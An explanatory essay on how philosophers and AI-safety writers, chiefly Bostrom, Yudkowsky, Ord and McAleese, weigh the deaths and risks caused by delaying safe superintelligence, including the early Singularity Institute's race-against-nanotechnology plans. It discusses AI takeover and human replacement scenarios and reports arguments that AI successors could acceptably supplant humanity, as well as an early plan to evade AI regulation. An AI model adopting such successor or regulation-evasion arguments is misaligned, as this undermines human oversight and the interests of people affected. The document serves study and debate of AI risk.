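# The cost of delay in reaching Friendly AI

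## Friendly AI and the question of how long to wait

Friendly AI is artificial intelligence that reliably acts for the good of human beings, even once it has become far more capable than they are. The term comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI. A superintelligence is an AI that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly every field, and many people who take the prospect seriously expect that a safe one would cure most diseases and help prevent wars and pandemics. If they are right, then in each year without it people die of things it could have stopped, and some other catastrophe may strike before it arrives. The cost of delay is the expected loss from reaching a safe superintelligence one unit of time later, such as a day or a year.

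A superintelligence might kill everyone if its makers launch it before they know how to make it safe. Waiting gives them time to learn, but it also means deaths that a Friendly AI could have prevented. People have therefore disagreed about how long to wait ever since they began trying to plan for Friendly AI.

### From Friendly AI to aligned superintelligence

In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, written for the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), Yudkowsky (2001) defined Friendly AI as the production of "human-benefiting, non-human-harming actions" by AI systems advanced enough to make real-world plans in pursuit of goals. The definition covers any system from one that has only just begun to plan to one far beyond the human level, with no upper limit. Yudkowsky thought an AI might cover that distance very quickly, since it could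 improve its own design, add hardware and run on transistors, which are much faster than neurons. He therefore ruled out any safeguard that works only while the AI is not very clever or believes something false, because it might work for a time but would then fail.

Yudkowsky used "Friendly", with a capital F, as a technical term for outward behaviour that a person would roughly call friendly. He did not mean that programmers should copy human feelings of friendship into a machine. A perfectly Friendly AI in charge of a city's traffic would direct the cars in whatever way actually minimises accidents, without being told in advance what to do in every situation. He left open what Friendly behaviour ultimately consists of. His usual short summary included "the elimination of involuntary pain, death, coercion, and stupidity", which he conceded would make sense to other humans but not to an early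 AI. Because the list includes involuntary death, a reader in 2001 could already infer that people die each year for lack of a Friendly AI.

Most writers now say "aligned superintelligence" instead of "Friendly AI". Yudkowsky also switched. *Interpersonal and socio-cultural alignment*, a post on the linguists' blog Language Log, endorses a reader's explanation that the everyday meaning of "friendly" kept misleading people. Yudkowsky (2015), in *AI alignment*, listed "Friendly AI" as another name for alignment, the research problem of how to develop very capable machines so that running them produces good outcomes. The word "alignment" comes from the image of a rocket that its builders have to aim.

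The two terms do not match perfectly. Many people now call an AI aligned if it does what its maker or user intends, whether or not the intention is good. *AI alignment is a dangerously overloaded term*, a post on the EA Forum (a discussion site of the effective altruism movement), proposes calling this property "aimability" and using "goalcraft" for the separate job of choosing goals that lead to the best outcomes. Friendly AI needs both. The distinction matters for the cost of delay because a superintelligence that faithfully serves a tyrant has aimability, but there is no reason to want it sooner. Delay counts as a loss only if the delayed system would have good goals as well as follow its makers' intentions.

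### The argument in steps

The argument from delay runs as follows.

1. Until a safe superintelligence exists, people go on dying of disease and old age, and civilisation goes on facing wars, pandemics and other threats.
2. A safe superintelligence would end much of this harm.
3. So, other things equal, it is better for a safe superintelligence to arrive earlier than later.
4. Other things may not be equal, because a system that arrives earlier has had less safety work and may be more likely to end in catastrophe.

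Yudkowsky, who once drew up designs for a Friendly AI, now calls with Nate Soares for a global ban on advanced AI in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) replied that one could equally say that if nobody builds it, everyone dies, since everyone now alive is on course to die within decades. He also noted that Yudkowsky and Soares seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay. If he reads them correctly, even the sharpest opponents in this dispute disagree about how long to wait.

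The claim that a superintelligence would end most of the harm is conjecture. Bostrom imagines therapies that regrow the neurons lost to Alzheimer's disease, cancer treatments without the side effects of chemotherapy, and sound advice on avoiding wars and countering new bioweapons. No one can test any of this beforehand. The cost of delay should also include only harm that nothing else would have ended sooner. Ordinary medicine, or AI well short of superintelligence, might slow ageing first, and Bostrom accepts that such a breakthrough could make a much longer wait worthwhile.

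An earlier launch is less safe only if someone would have used the extra time. If researchers spent ten more years learning how to control such systems, the launch could be much safer. If they learn nothing in that time, the world suffers all the harm of the delay and then launches the same dangerous system.

### The heart patient

Time affects two kinds of risk differently. A state risk accumulates for as long as the world stays in a given condition. The EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* gives the example of an asteroid strike. If nobody develops a way to deflect asteroids, one of a certain size is more likely to hit Earth by 2030 than by 2029. A transition risk, which Bostrom also calls a step risk, is incurred once, when the world passes from one condition to another. The usual example is launching a superintelligence, meaning fully deploying it. Bostrom treats launch as a single moment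 to keep the reasoning simple, but says that it may in fact be a gradual spread through the economy.

State risks and transition risks call for different responses. When Andy Fitch interviewed the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord about *The Precipice*, Ord's book on threats to humanity's future, he said that we should meet state risks as fast as possible and manage transition risks as sustainably as possible. This advice conflicts for superintelligence, because its launch is a transition, which calls for care, but a successful launch would shrink many state risks, which calls for speed.

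Bostrom compares the decision to launch to that of a patient with severe heart disease. Without an operation, the patient can expect to live some months more. The chance of a fatal attack on any one day is small, but it accumulates over time. This is the state risk. Bypass surgery carries a much higher chance of immediate death, which is the transition risk, but if it goes well the patient gains many years in better health. Whether and when to operate depends on how the patient feels about risk, how much he values distant years against near ones, how much better life would be afterwards, and whether a more skilful surgeon is likely to become available. Each of these factors has a counterpart in the decision to launch. Safety research corresponds to the more skilful surgeon, except that the improvement comes only if somebody does the research.

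Tam Hunt and Roman Yampolskiy, among others, have compared building superintelligence to Russian roulette. Bostrom thinks this comparison is wrong because it misdescribes the alternative. Someone who refuses to play roulette is safe, whereas a heart patient who refuses an operation still has heart disease. In his view, humanity has no risk-free option, only different paths with different hazards. That seems right, but it doesn't settle how long to wait or whether to proceed at all. A heart patient can have excellent reasons to postpone an operation by a year, and some operations are so dangerous that the patient should never have them.

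The comparison is weakest on consent, because the patient decides only for himself while whoever launches a superintelligence decides for everybody. In *Full speed ahead*, a reply to Bostrom, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström insists that people's actual preferences count, and that informed consent matters when everyone's lives are at stake. A defender of speed could answer that most people are confused about what they really want. Häggström calls this a kind of paternalism, and he does not favour a paternalism that accepts a 95% chance of everyone dying for the sake of radically longer lives. His objection concerns who may choose, and it does not refute Bostrom's claim that the baseline is dangerous. It also applies to waiting, because a long wait has victims who did not agree to it either, such as a dying person who would gladly have taken the risk.

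### Hazard rates, and whose lives count

Writers on the subject use hazard rates to compare an accumulating danger with a one-time danger. A hazard rate is the chance per year of dying, or of a catastrophe, given survival so far. Suppose a phone has a 10% chance of breaking in any year in which it still works. Its chance of lasting one year is 0.9, its chance of lasting two is 0.9 × 0.9, and its chance of lasting ten is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. The chance that the phone still works keeps falling even though the hazard rate stays the same. When a hazard rate is constant, the average lifetime is one divided by the rate, or ten years for the phone.

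Bostrom takes the average remaining life of people now alive to be about 40 years, which makes their yearly risk of death one in 40, or 2.5%. He supposes that after a successful launch, medicine could keep everyone's risk at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. That risk is about 0.07% a year, which corresponds to a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. The 2.5% figure is a simplification, since the true risk is far lower for a child and far higher for an 85-year-old.

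Civilisation also has a hazard rate. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. Ord's examples of the latter include a collapse that leaves people as foragers for ever and a totalitarian regime that nobody can overthrow. *What is existential security*, a commentary on Ord's book, points out that even a very low yearly risk, if steady, makes such a catastrophe practically certain given enough time. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the chance is 0.1% a year. Humanity would then have about a 37% chance of getting through a thousand years and less than a 1% chance of getting through five thousand. So even someone who cares only about the survival of the species has a reason not to wait for ever. But they have little reason to hurry on those numbers, since each year of waiting carries only a 0.1% risk.

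Which of the two hazards should set the pace depends on the moral question of whose interests count. A person-affecting view, as the term is used here, counts only the interests of people who exist now. A family choosing a house usually thinks this way, considering the wishes of its three children but not those of a fourth it might have had. An impersonal view also counts everyone who might come to exist. A town that pays extra to bury its toxic waste in casks that last a thousand years is thinking about people not yet born, whoever they turn out to be. Ord takes this wider view, and told Fitch that future people count no less than people alive today.

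On the person-affecting view, most of the cost of delay is the ordinary deaths of living people, and the relevant hazard is something like Bostrom's 2.5% a year. On the impersonal view, those deaths still count, but the survival of humanity and all its possible descendants outweighs them, so the relevant hazard is the much smaller chance of an existential catastrophe. The heart patient is a good analogy for each living person, since everyone has a fatal condition, but a poor one for humanity. The species does not have a fatal condition, or not in the same way, because children replace the dead, and a botched launch would end that replacement too.

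The difference between impersonal and person-affecting views explains much of why Bostrom's earlier and later work can seem to disagree about speed. According to *Superintelligence 27*, a set of discussion notes on his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, he then judged the state risks of the world before advanced AI to be low compared with the step risk from AI, and so considered fast progress in computer hardware largely undesirable. The same notes remark that a person-affecting view favours speed. In 2026, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* adopted that view and reached answers that favoured moving faster. In a note to the forum version, Bostrom explained that he had also planned an impersonal analysis but left it out for length, and that a verdict on the best timeline all things considered would need factors the paper does not cover.

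### Three questions that look like one

People who argue about the cost of delay are often answering different questions. One is when the world should launch a superintelligence, if it could choose. Bostrom describes this as imagining a knob with dates on it, and he uses his timing models to work out where to set it. He is explicit that nobody controls such a knob. The ideal date may be impossible to achieve, or achievable only by methods that could make the timing much worse, so he says that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

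A single project must also decide what to do given that its rivals will act whatever it chooses. The best launch date for the world might be five years off, while a competitor plans to launch next year. If the careful project waits, the world gets the competitor's launch instead of a later and safer one. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) mathematically models such a race, in which a catastrophe would hit all the players alike. Because the same loss appears in every player's payoff, it cancels out when each player compares deployment times, so even an enormous shared risk slows nobody down. This result depends on the symmetry, and a developer that believed its own system was much safer than its rivals' would calculate differently. Still, the model helps explain why every project might go ahead even if everyone agreed that the world should wait.

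A funder, whether a donor or a government agency, decides which work to support but usually doesn't control any launch date. It can pay for research that brings capable AI sooner, research that makes AI safer whenever it comes, or work such as pandemic defence, which lowers the state risk and so makes each year of waiting less dangerous. Yudkowsky had views on this early on. The contents list of *Creating Friendly AI* marks the policy options of regulation and relinquishment with a minus sign and "selective support" with a plus.

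The usual mistake is to treat an answer to one of these questions as an answer to another. Someone shows that every day of delay leads to more deaths, and concludes that donors should back whichever project is moving fastest. That conclusion also assumes that the project is on course to build a safe system and not merely a powerful one, that the money would speed it up, and that its rivals would not respond by taking fewer safety precautions.

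These are practical questions in 2026, because leading laboratories are developing more capable systems but have also paused parts of that work for safety. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (October 2026) analyses a laboratory in this position. In its analysis, the step hazard stops during a pause but the state hazard continues, so another month of waiting is worthwhile only if what the laboratory learns reduces the danger ahead by more than the month adds.

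## What a day of delay costs

Whether a pause is worthwhile depends partly on what each day of it costs, which writers have measured in different ways. Some count the people who die during the pause, some estimate the chance that something ends civilisation in the meantime, and some count the people who would have lived if humanity had settled the stars sooner. The largest figure is more than 10²⁸ times the smallest, yet it gives the least reason to hurry.

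### People who die while the world waits

About 170,000 people die every day, according to Bostrom's 2026 paper on timing. That is one person in 47,000 each day, or 62 million people a year. Older texts often give 150,000 a day, which was about right around 2000. The number has risen because there are more people and more of them are old, and it may pass 200,000 a day by 2035.

People have long used such figures to argue about which kind of AI to build. In one online discussion, a participant asked which would be faster to construct, a Friendly AI that was provably safe by design or a "tool AI" with fail-safes but no such proof. (A tool AI answers questions or does set tasks without pursuing goals of its own.) The participant thought nothing else mattered, because about 100,000 lives a day were at stake. Someone replied with a rule from disaster response, "Don't just do something, stand there!",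 meaning that in an emergency it is worth taking the time to make sure of doing the right thing. The death figure is a reason to want whichever safe system would come sooner, but it can't be used to work out which one that is.

A superintelligence could not prevent all 170,000 daily deaths. Most people die of ageing and other medical causes, but Bostrom assumes that everyone would still face a 0.07% yearly risk of death after a successful launch. In a population of 8 billion, that is 5.7 million deaths a year, or about 16,000 a day. On his assumptions, a safe superintelligence would therefore prevent about 154,000 deaths a day. He considers this conservative, since a superintelligence might also reduce accidents, infections and suicides.

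Nobody knows whether a superintelligence could reverse ageing. If it could cure cancer but not old age, many of the people it saved would die of something else a few years later. Bostrom works out a case in which people gain only 20 years on average. A count of daily deaths treats a rescue that adds 20 years the same as one that adds 1,400, so it is a poor measure of the loss until someone specifies how much life each rescue would add.

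Bostrom also assumes in his models that death rates fall immediately at launch. Elsewhere in the same paper, he expects medical advances from AI just short of superintelligence to spread slowly, because clinical trials and worldwide distribution take time. A superintelligence might design treatments much faster, but somebody would still have to test them, manufacture them and get them to billions of people. If that took ten years, a patient with a year to live would die whether the launch happened today or next month.

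This lag does not reduce the number of deaths that delay causes. If treatments always arrive ten years after launch, then launching a day later means they arrive a day later, and a day's worth of people still die. The victims are people who will fall ill in ten years' time rather than people who are ill now.

Bostrom's simplified death rate of 2.5% a year implies 200 million deaths a year among 8 billion people, more than three times the real number. The true rate is about 0.8%, because much of the world's population is young and most people alive today will die decades from now. A constant 2.5% rate counts many of those deaths too early, so for a delay of a year or two, his model overstates the loss of life roughly threefold.

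Some opponents of a pause call these deaths a harm done by whoever imposes it. They compare a government that forbids AI research to someone who stops an operation by holding a gun to the surgeon's head. Others answer that people blame a factory whose chemicals cause cancer, but not a scientist who retires a year before she would have found a cure. A ban does look more like threatening the surgeon than like retiring early. But if the operation might kill everyone in the hospital, stopping the surgeon could be right. Bostrom writes of the costs of waiting, which leaves the question of blame open.

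### The reply that a rogue superintelligence saves nobody

*But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, by Yudkowsky and Soares, agrees that delaying a safe superintelligence would lead to more deaths. It argues that delay does not do so as things stand, because the superintelligence that people would actually get from rushing "kills exactly the same people". Yudkowsky had made a similar point years earlier in his essay *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*. He wrote that AI researchers find it easy to imagine a rival beating them to a discovery or their company running out of money, but he doubted that "the thud of six billion bodies falling" was as real to them.

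The expected number of deaths from a day's delay is the number that a safe superintelligence would prevent in a day, multiplied by the chance that the launch produces a safe one. If it would prevent 154,000 deaths a day, the expected number is about 139,000 with a 90% chance of success and 7,700 with a 5% chance. Yudkowsky and Soares think success is so unlikely at present that, on their view, the expected number is close to zero.

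With 8 billion people alive, each percentage point of risk that a launch kills everyone amounts to 80 million expected deaths, about as many as occur in 15 months of ordinary life. So if one simply counts lives, a year's delay must lower the risk by about 0.8 percentage points to save as many people as die during it. A ten-year pause that cut the risk from 2% to 1% would save 80 million people in expectation, but some 680 million would die during the pause. If the same pause cut the risk from 50% to 40%, it would save 800 million in expectation. People who put the initial risk at 2% and people who put it at 50% can therefore agree on the death statistics and still disagree about the pause.

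Yudkowsky and Soares also call the choice between launching now and losing the benefits forever a false dichotomy. They would regard it as a great tragedy if nobody ever created minds smarter than ours. Their objection is fair against the cruder arguments for speed, but weaker against Bostrom's timing models, which allow a launch in any year.

In the meantime, they say, other methods would give sick and dying people better odds. Researchers can develop gene therapies and cancer vaccines without superintelligence, and narrow AI built for a particular medical task can help them. Bostrom gives an example of how much this could matter. Suppose people became confident that medicine would slow age-related decline by 90% within five years. Waiting 50 years would then carry about the same risk of death as waiting 9.5 years does now (five years at the full rate plus 45 at a tenth of it). Bostrom does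 not estimate the chance of such a breakthrough, and some readers have reasonably complained about this.

The other method that Yudkowsky and Soares recommend is brain preservation, which aims to keep a dead person's brain intact until medicine can revive them. *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an early paper by Bostrom, also lists the revival of frozen patients among the things a superintelligence could probably do. If so, delay would do a preserved person very little harm. But nobody has ever revived a preserved person, and hardly any of the 170,000 people who die each day have arranged to be preserved.

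### The chance that everyone dies first

During a delay, the world also remains at risk of extinction from some other catastrophe. To compare that risk with ordinary deaths, one can multiply the yearly chance of extinction by the number of people alive. With 8 billion people and the illustrative 0.1% a year from the previous section, this gives 8 million expected deaths a year, or about 22,000 a day, roughly an eighth of the number of ordinary deaths. The daily figure is an average that reflects a small chance of everyone dying at once, so on almost every day nobody would die from this cause.

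Someone who holds a person-affecting view can add the 22,000 to the ordinary deaths. On an impersonal view, the figure is far too low because it leaves out every later generation.

But a delay might also make the eventual launch safer. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, compared the two effects. He guessed that a superintelligence launched in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of alignment research would reduce that risk by about one percentage point. At that rate, researchers would need about 50 years to solve the problem.

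McAleese took estimates of the other risks from Ord's *The Precipice*, which puts the chance of an existential catastrophe over a century at 1 in 1,000 each for nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage. It gives 1 in 10,000 for natural pandemics, and the same for asteroids, supervolcanoes and other natural dangers combined. These are all state risks, and together they come to about 0.003% a year, or roughly 700 expected deaths a day, far below the illustrative 22,000. A year's delay would remove about 300 times as much risk as it added. McAleese thinks that if these were the only other dangers, humanity could postpone superintelligence for a thousand years without adding much risk.

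New technologies also pose existential risks. Ord gives engineered pandemics a 1 in 30 chance of causing an existential catastrophe this century, unforeseen dangers caused by humans another 1 in 30, and other human-made risks 1 in 50. If these risks are independent, they total about 8%, close to his 10% for AI. McAleese treats these risks as step risks. A safe superintelligence might help people handle such technologies, so its early arrival could spare them several dangerous steps. Bostrom's early paper made the same argument about nanotechnology and concluded that humanity should build superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible".

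McAleese concludes that delay tends to lower total existential risk if the risk from AI is large relative to the sum of the other risks, and to raise it if the AI risk is relatively small. This is a useful rule of thumb, but a decision about one more year depends on how much each risk changes in that year. Spread evenly over a century, 8% is less than 0.1% a year, far below the one percentage point a year that McAleese credits to alignment research. On his figures, delay therefore lowers total risk even with the new technologies included.

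The dangers might not be spread evenly over time. If the whole 8% fell in the decade just before superintelligence was due, launching ten years earlier would avoid at most that 8%. But it would also give up ten years of alignment research, which would have lowered the risk by ten percentage points. Delay would still be slightly safer, though if research lowered the risk by only half a point a year, launching early would be safer. Instead of changing the launch date, governments and funders could hold back the most dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones, a policy that Bostrom calls differential technological development.

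McAleese calls his own estimates very uncertain, but argues that being within a factor of ten is good enough to compare existential risks, because they differ by several orders of magnitude. That is precise enough for the 300-fold gap between alignment progress and state risk, but not for comparing 8% with 10%, where a small error in either number reverses the order. The 8% rests on one writer's judgement, and about 40% of it comes from dangers that nobody has identified. Estimates for AI vary too. Of two expert surveys that McAleese cites, one gives an average 18% chance that human-level AI causes an existential catastrophe, while the other gives a median of 5% for an extremely bad outcome. These estimates are precise enough to rule out asteroids as a reason to rush, but not to settle whether engineered pandemics are one.

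### The lives that never begin

The largest estimate of the cost of delay comes from *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom 2003). Bostrom starts from the idea that stars are now heating and lighting empty space, and that an advanced civilisation could use their energy to support happy lives. That energy goes to waste every year until humanity reaches the stars.

Nick Bostrom's calculation in "Astronomical Waste" covers the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, which he estimates has about 10¹³ stars. A civilisation that built computers around a star might get 10⁴² operations per second out of it, while a human brain performs perhaps 10¹⁷. Each star could therefore run 10²⁵ simulated human minds, and the whole supercluster 10³⁸. If a life lasts about a century, each century of delay means roughly 10³⁸ fewer lives, or about 10²⁹ fewer for each second.

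For readers who doubt that a simulation could be a person, Bostrom gives a second estimate that uses only biological humans. With 10¹⁰ of them around each star, the supercluster would hold 10²³ people, and delay would lose more than 10¹³ lives a second. A day of delay would therefore lose on the order of 10³³ simulated lives or 10¹⁸ biological ones. The two figures differ greatly, but Bostrom says the exact numbers do not matter for his purposes as long as they are huge.

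Numbers like these can seem to justify almost any haste, but the same reasoning can also support slowing down. The EA Forum post *Is rushing friendly AI our best hope of preventing grey goo* (grey goo is an imagined swarm of self-copying nanomachines) starts from 10⁵² possible future lives. By its calculation, even a 10⁻⁴⁰ chance of saving them would be worth a trillion lives today, so at $3,000 a life, the world should be willing to spend $3 quadrillion on rushing to build Friendly AI. But rushing could also cause extinction, and the chance of that is surely greater than 10⁻⁴⁰, so the same multiplication would justify spending even more on slowing down.

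Bostrom drew the opposite lesson from his figures, and the reasoning is easy to reconstruct. Suppose that a civilisation spread across the supercluster would last for T years at full size. Starting d years late costs it the fraction d/T of everything it could have had. An existential catastrophe costs it everything, so lowering the chance of one by Δ is worth the fraction Δ of the whole. The two balance when

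d = Δ × T

If T is one billion years and Δ is one percentage point, d is 10 million years. Because galaxies last for billions of years, Bostrom says that reducing existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of over 10 million years. By the same formula, a one-day delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by as little as three parts in a trillion.

The number of lives per second cancels out of the formula because it multiplies the loss from delay and the loss from catastrophe alike, so a larger number doesn't favour speed. Extinction matters more because it would be permanent, whereas any delay people could realistically cause would last years or decades. Bostrom therefore thinks that a utilitarian, who wants as much total well-being as possible, can simply aim to minimise existential risk.

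The formula behind the 10 million years leaves out the risks that accumulate during the wait, so the figure isn't a recommendation to wait that long. At Ord's rate for natural dangers alone, waiting would add one percentage point of risk in about 10,000 years. At McAleese's 0.003% a year, it would take about 330 years, and at 0.1% a year only ten. So even for someone who cares about the whole future of the universe, background risk limits how long it makes sense to wait for a given gain in safety, and the lives lost to delay itself hardly affect that limit.

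Bostrom's conclusion also depends on T being enormous. If civilisation went on facing a 0.1% yearly chance of destruction after a successful launch, it would last a thousand years on average, and one percentage point would be worth only ten years of delay. Valuing each future year 1% less than the year before would shrink the ten years to about one. Bostrom says his conclusion can survive some discounting of this kind, but it would not hold at that rate. He also has to assume that the future lives would be worth living, which he considers a modest assumption because people who could settle a supercluster could probably arrange tolerable lives. Sceptics doubt that anyone can predict the well-being of people so distant.

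*Astronomical Waste* also considers a person-affecting utilitarian. If nobody alive today will ever benefit from settling space, each living person would lose about 40 years of life to extinction, a terrible loss but one Bostrom puts in the same broad range as world poverty and disease. The stakes are higher if people alive now might live long enough to benefit. Bostrom thought it unreasonable to put the chance of the necessary breakthroughs below about 1%. The utilitarian must then weigh the risk of a species-wide catastrophe against the risk of dying of old age before the benefits arrive. Bostrom stated this case for speed in 2003, more than twenty years before he modeled it.

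### Whether AI successors would count

A superintelligence that wiped out humanity might go on to settle the galaxy itself, whereas an asteroid that sterilised the Earth would leave nobody to do so. Some effective altruists have argued that this undermines the usual utilitarian case for delay. If AIs can have lives worth living, a universe full of them would not be wasted. Utilitarians give no special weight to the human species, so human extinction would be a disaster mainly for the people alive at the time, who also stand to lose from delay.

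On this argument, a utilitarian who wants delay needs a further premise, such as that the AIs would not be conscious, would suffer, or would fill the universe with things of little value. The critics say supporters of delay rarely defend such premises, and suspect that many of them simply prefer humans. They compare an AI takeover to the ordinary succession of generations, in which everyone also dies and others carry on.

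Bostrom's definition allows this challenge. *Astronomical Waste* defines an existential risk as one that would annihilate "Earth-originating intelligent life" or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. An AI built on Earth could qualify as such life, so its takeover would be an existential catastrophe only if it made the future much worse.

One common answer is that our descendants will share our genes and much of our culture, so they will probably care about many of the things we do, whereas a rogue AI might care about none of them. In an early paper, Bostrom imagines a superintelligence that turns the Earth and then parts of space into paperclip factories. The critics respond that real AIs will learn from human writing and may inherit much from it. They say we know too little about these AIs to assume that their civilisation would be worse than ours.

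A better answer is that the case for delay doesn't require an AI civilisation to be worthless. Suppose it would be 90% as valuable as a human one. Preventing a takeover would then save a tenth of the future's value, and by Bostrom's formula one percentage point less risk would still justify a million years of delay. The argument fails only if the AI future would be almost exactly as good in expectation as the human one, or better, and we know too little to make so precise a claim. Our ignorance is a reason to keep the choice open, because replacement is irreversible, whereas if humanity waits it can still create AI successors once it understands whether they are conscious and what they would value.

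The critics are still right that the utilitarian argument needs a view on the worth of AI lives. If AI successors are expected to do better than humans, the formula now favours speed, even if it leads to human extinction. People who want humanity to survive for its own sake can reject that conclusion, but not on utilitarian grounds.

| What is counted | Cost of one day's delay | What the figure depends on | What it implies about haste |
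|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths of living people | About 170,000 deaths, of which a safe superintelligence might prevent 154,000 | The chance that the launch succeeds, and how far medicine can reverse ageing | Hurry, unless a year's wait lowers the risk of universal death by about 0.8 percentage points or more |
| Background existential risk | About 22,000 expected deaths at 0.1% a year, or about 700 from state risks alone on Ord's estimates | Guesses about technologies that do not yet exist | Wait while safety research removes more risk each year than the world adds |
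| Unrealised future lives | Of the order of 10³³ simulated lives or 10¹⁸ biological ones | How long a safe civilisation would last, and what AI successors' lives are worth | Put safety first, with background risk as the main limit on waiting |

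## How urgency ranked projects at the early Singularity Institute

Background risk limits how long it makes sense to wait for a safer AI, and in the late 1990s Yudkowsky thought that risk was enormous. He expected nanotechnology, meaning machines that build things molecule by molecule and can copy themselves, to lead to a war that would probably kill everyone by about 2015. He used that deadline to decide which technology to pursue, how to organise the work and which research deserved funding. In July 2000 he and a few supporters founded the Singularity Institute to build the AI he had in mind, and they soon dropped much of his original plan.

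### Beating the nanotechnologists

Yudkowsky made his case on the Extropians mailing list, a forum for people who hoped to overcome ageing and other human limits through technology. Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026) describes the list as the birthplace of today's transhumanist futurism.

In December 1998 he told the list that he wanted AI soon "primarily to beat the nanotechnologists". He expected grey goo to kill everyone a few years after 2000, unless nuclear war came first. He saw no point in trying to slow the research, since that would only put the technology in the hands of Saddam Hussein instead of Zyvex, a company trying to build molecular machines. Brown (1998), the list member who quoted these remarks, found grey goo implausible. Brown argued that even a fairly specialised molecular assembler would have more components than a space shuttle, so progress would come in small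 steps and no group would get far ahead of the others.

In a reply of January 1999, Yudkowsky explained why he thought nanoweapons would destroy the world when nuclear weapons had not. He argued that a country could develop them with less visible preparation, strike first with more success and gain more by using them. Deterrence would therefore fail, and threatened nuclear powers might attack before their rivals were ready. He dismissed defensive nanomachines because he thought they might stop a malfunctioning assembler but never a military one. In *Major Technologies*, Yudkowsky (1999) wrote that the main hope of survival was a "quick kill" in AI, which he wanted to attempt with an open-source effort on the scale of Linux. By November, after reading about the two world wars, he had stopped worrying about grey goo, which he now thought any half-sane designer could avoid, and worried instead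 that governments would build nanoweapons and use them.

He also gave the list his estimates in March 1999. He put humanity's chance of survival at 30% at most. He thought 2020 was the most realistic date for a self-improving AI, but he expected nanotechnological war before 2015. On the most optimistic view, his own project might finish in 2006, but war could come as early as 2003. War came before AI in both comparisons, so he wanted to speed up AI. Daily deaths played no part in this reasoning. He said that, as an altruist, he did not care whether superintelligence came now or in ten thousand years, provided that humanity survived long enough to build it.

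den Otter (1999), who quoted the figures, objected that Yudkowsky overrated the danger from "fairly dumb tech in the hands of fairly dumb people" and underrated the danger from superintelligent AI. He proposed escaping to Mars and delaying superintelligence at almost any cost until he could become one himself. Yudkowsky answered that if everyone reasoned this way they would all sabotage one another. He concluded that people should create a superintelligent AI as fast as possible, "almost regardless" of whether it was more likely to be hostile or benevolent.

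Three numbers show how he could reach so strange a conclusion. Let *n* be the chance that humanity survives nanotechnology if it comes before AI, *a* the chance that an AI built in a hurry turns out well, and *b* the chance that one built later and more carefully does. Suppose too that the hurried AI would beat nanotechnology and that a benevolent one would remove the danger from it. Hurrying then gives humanity a chance *a* of survival, while waiting gives it *n* × *b*. Hurrying is better as long as

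b / a < 1 / n

If *n* is 0.3, extra care is worth the delay only if it more than triples the chance of a good AI. If *n* is 0.99, raising that chance from 50% to a little over 50.5% is enough.

Yudkowsky's fear of nanotechnology made *n* small. He also had reason to think *b* was hardly larger than *a*. In another reply that March, he imagined himself and a friend becoming superintelligent, and wrote that they would do nothing irrevocable until they were clever enough to reach the same truth whatever ideas they had started with. He recognised that others might doubt this. But if it also held for an AI, its programmers' care over its goals would matter very little, since the AI would work out for itself what was right.

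### A target date for the Singularity

*The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 2000) turned this argument into a programme of work. Yudkowsky used "Singularity" to mean the creation of a smarter-than-human intelligence. He planned to reach it by building a seed AI, a program that starts out less intelligent than a human but redesigns itself repeatedly until it is far more intelligent. He announced the plan on New Year's Day 2000 with a target date of 2010, assuming that work began soon, and added in the plan itself that 2005 would be better. He regarded these dates as the probable deadline for beating more destructive technologies, not as the most likely dates for finishing a seed AI.

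An appendix called "Navigation" gives the reasoning behind the date. Navigation was his name for choosing between possible futures, as opposed to predicting a single one. Each action changes the probability of each future, so the value of an action *A* is the sum, over all the futures *F*, of how likely *F* is after *A* times how good *F* would be:

value(A) = Σ P(F given A) × V(F)

He gave the example of two actions. One has a 30% chance of leading to nanotechnological war and a 50% chance of leading to the Singularity, while the other has chances of 20% and 45%. He did not say which is better, because that depends on the values assigned to the outcomes. If the remaining outcomes have a value of zero, the second action is better whenever the war would be more than half as bad as the Singularity would be good. He admitted that he never did such calculations, and thought it was enough to get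 the relative quantities right to within a factor of ten.

He found deadlines using "Current Rate No Singularity" (CRNS) time. A technology's CRNS time is the date by which the world would develop it at the present pace if none of the other technologies on his list arrived to speed it up.

| Technology | Yudkowsky's CRNS date |
|---|---|
| Nanotechnology | 2010 or earlier, as the 50% point |
| Adults re-engineered to be more rational | 2015 |
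| AI | 2020 |
| Headbands that link a brain to a computer | 2020 |
| People with brains modified in childhood, now old enough to contribute | 2030 |
| Uploading, or moving a human mind into a computer | 2040 |

Yudkowsky thought AI was ten years behind nanotechnology and uploading thirty years behind, and that money and effort could close the first gap but not the second. He concluded that people who preferred uploading should not sabotage AI, because the infighting would make both less likely and a nanotechnological war more likely. "I don't think we can afford to be picky," he wrote about the kind of Singularity.

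Yudkowsky ranked AI first because he judged that it was easier to invest in and to accelerate. The dates alone would not have put it first, since the headbands had the same date and the more rational adults had an earlier one, though such people would still have been far from superintelligent. He acknowledged skipping over a lot, including where his dates came from. The choice of AI therefore depended on his guesses about when nanotechnology would arrive and how much faster AI could go if people tried.

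### An industry, and what to do if it lost the race

In January 2000 Yudkowsky did not think a private team could build a seed AI in time. He considered a mind too complex for any one project with a realistic budget, so he planned to start an industry, as the basic protocols of the Web had. Volunteers would develop the core of the AI as open-source software, along with a new programming language called Flare. Companies would at first use the AI for dull work such as finding bugs in other programs. Since information technology made up half of capital spending in the United States, he expected that significantly cutting the cost of software development would attract a great many firms, whose improvements would flow back to the project.

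The deadline also shaped his politics. He expected to resist attempts to regulate AI, or to evade the rules if governments adopted them, and he thought an inconvenient enough law might force the project to move to Australia or China. He had already given up a plan to run the final program across the Internet, mainly because it would have been a tempting target for regulators and protesters.

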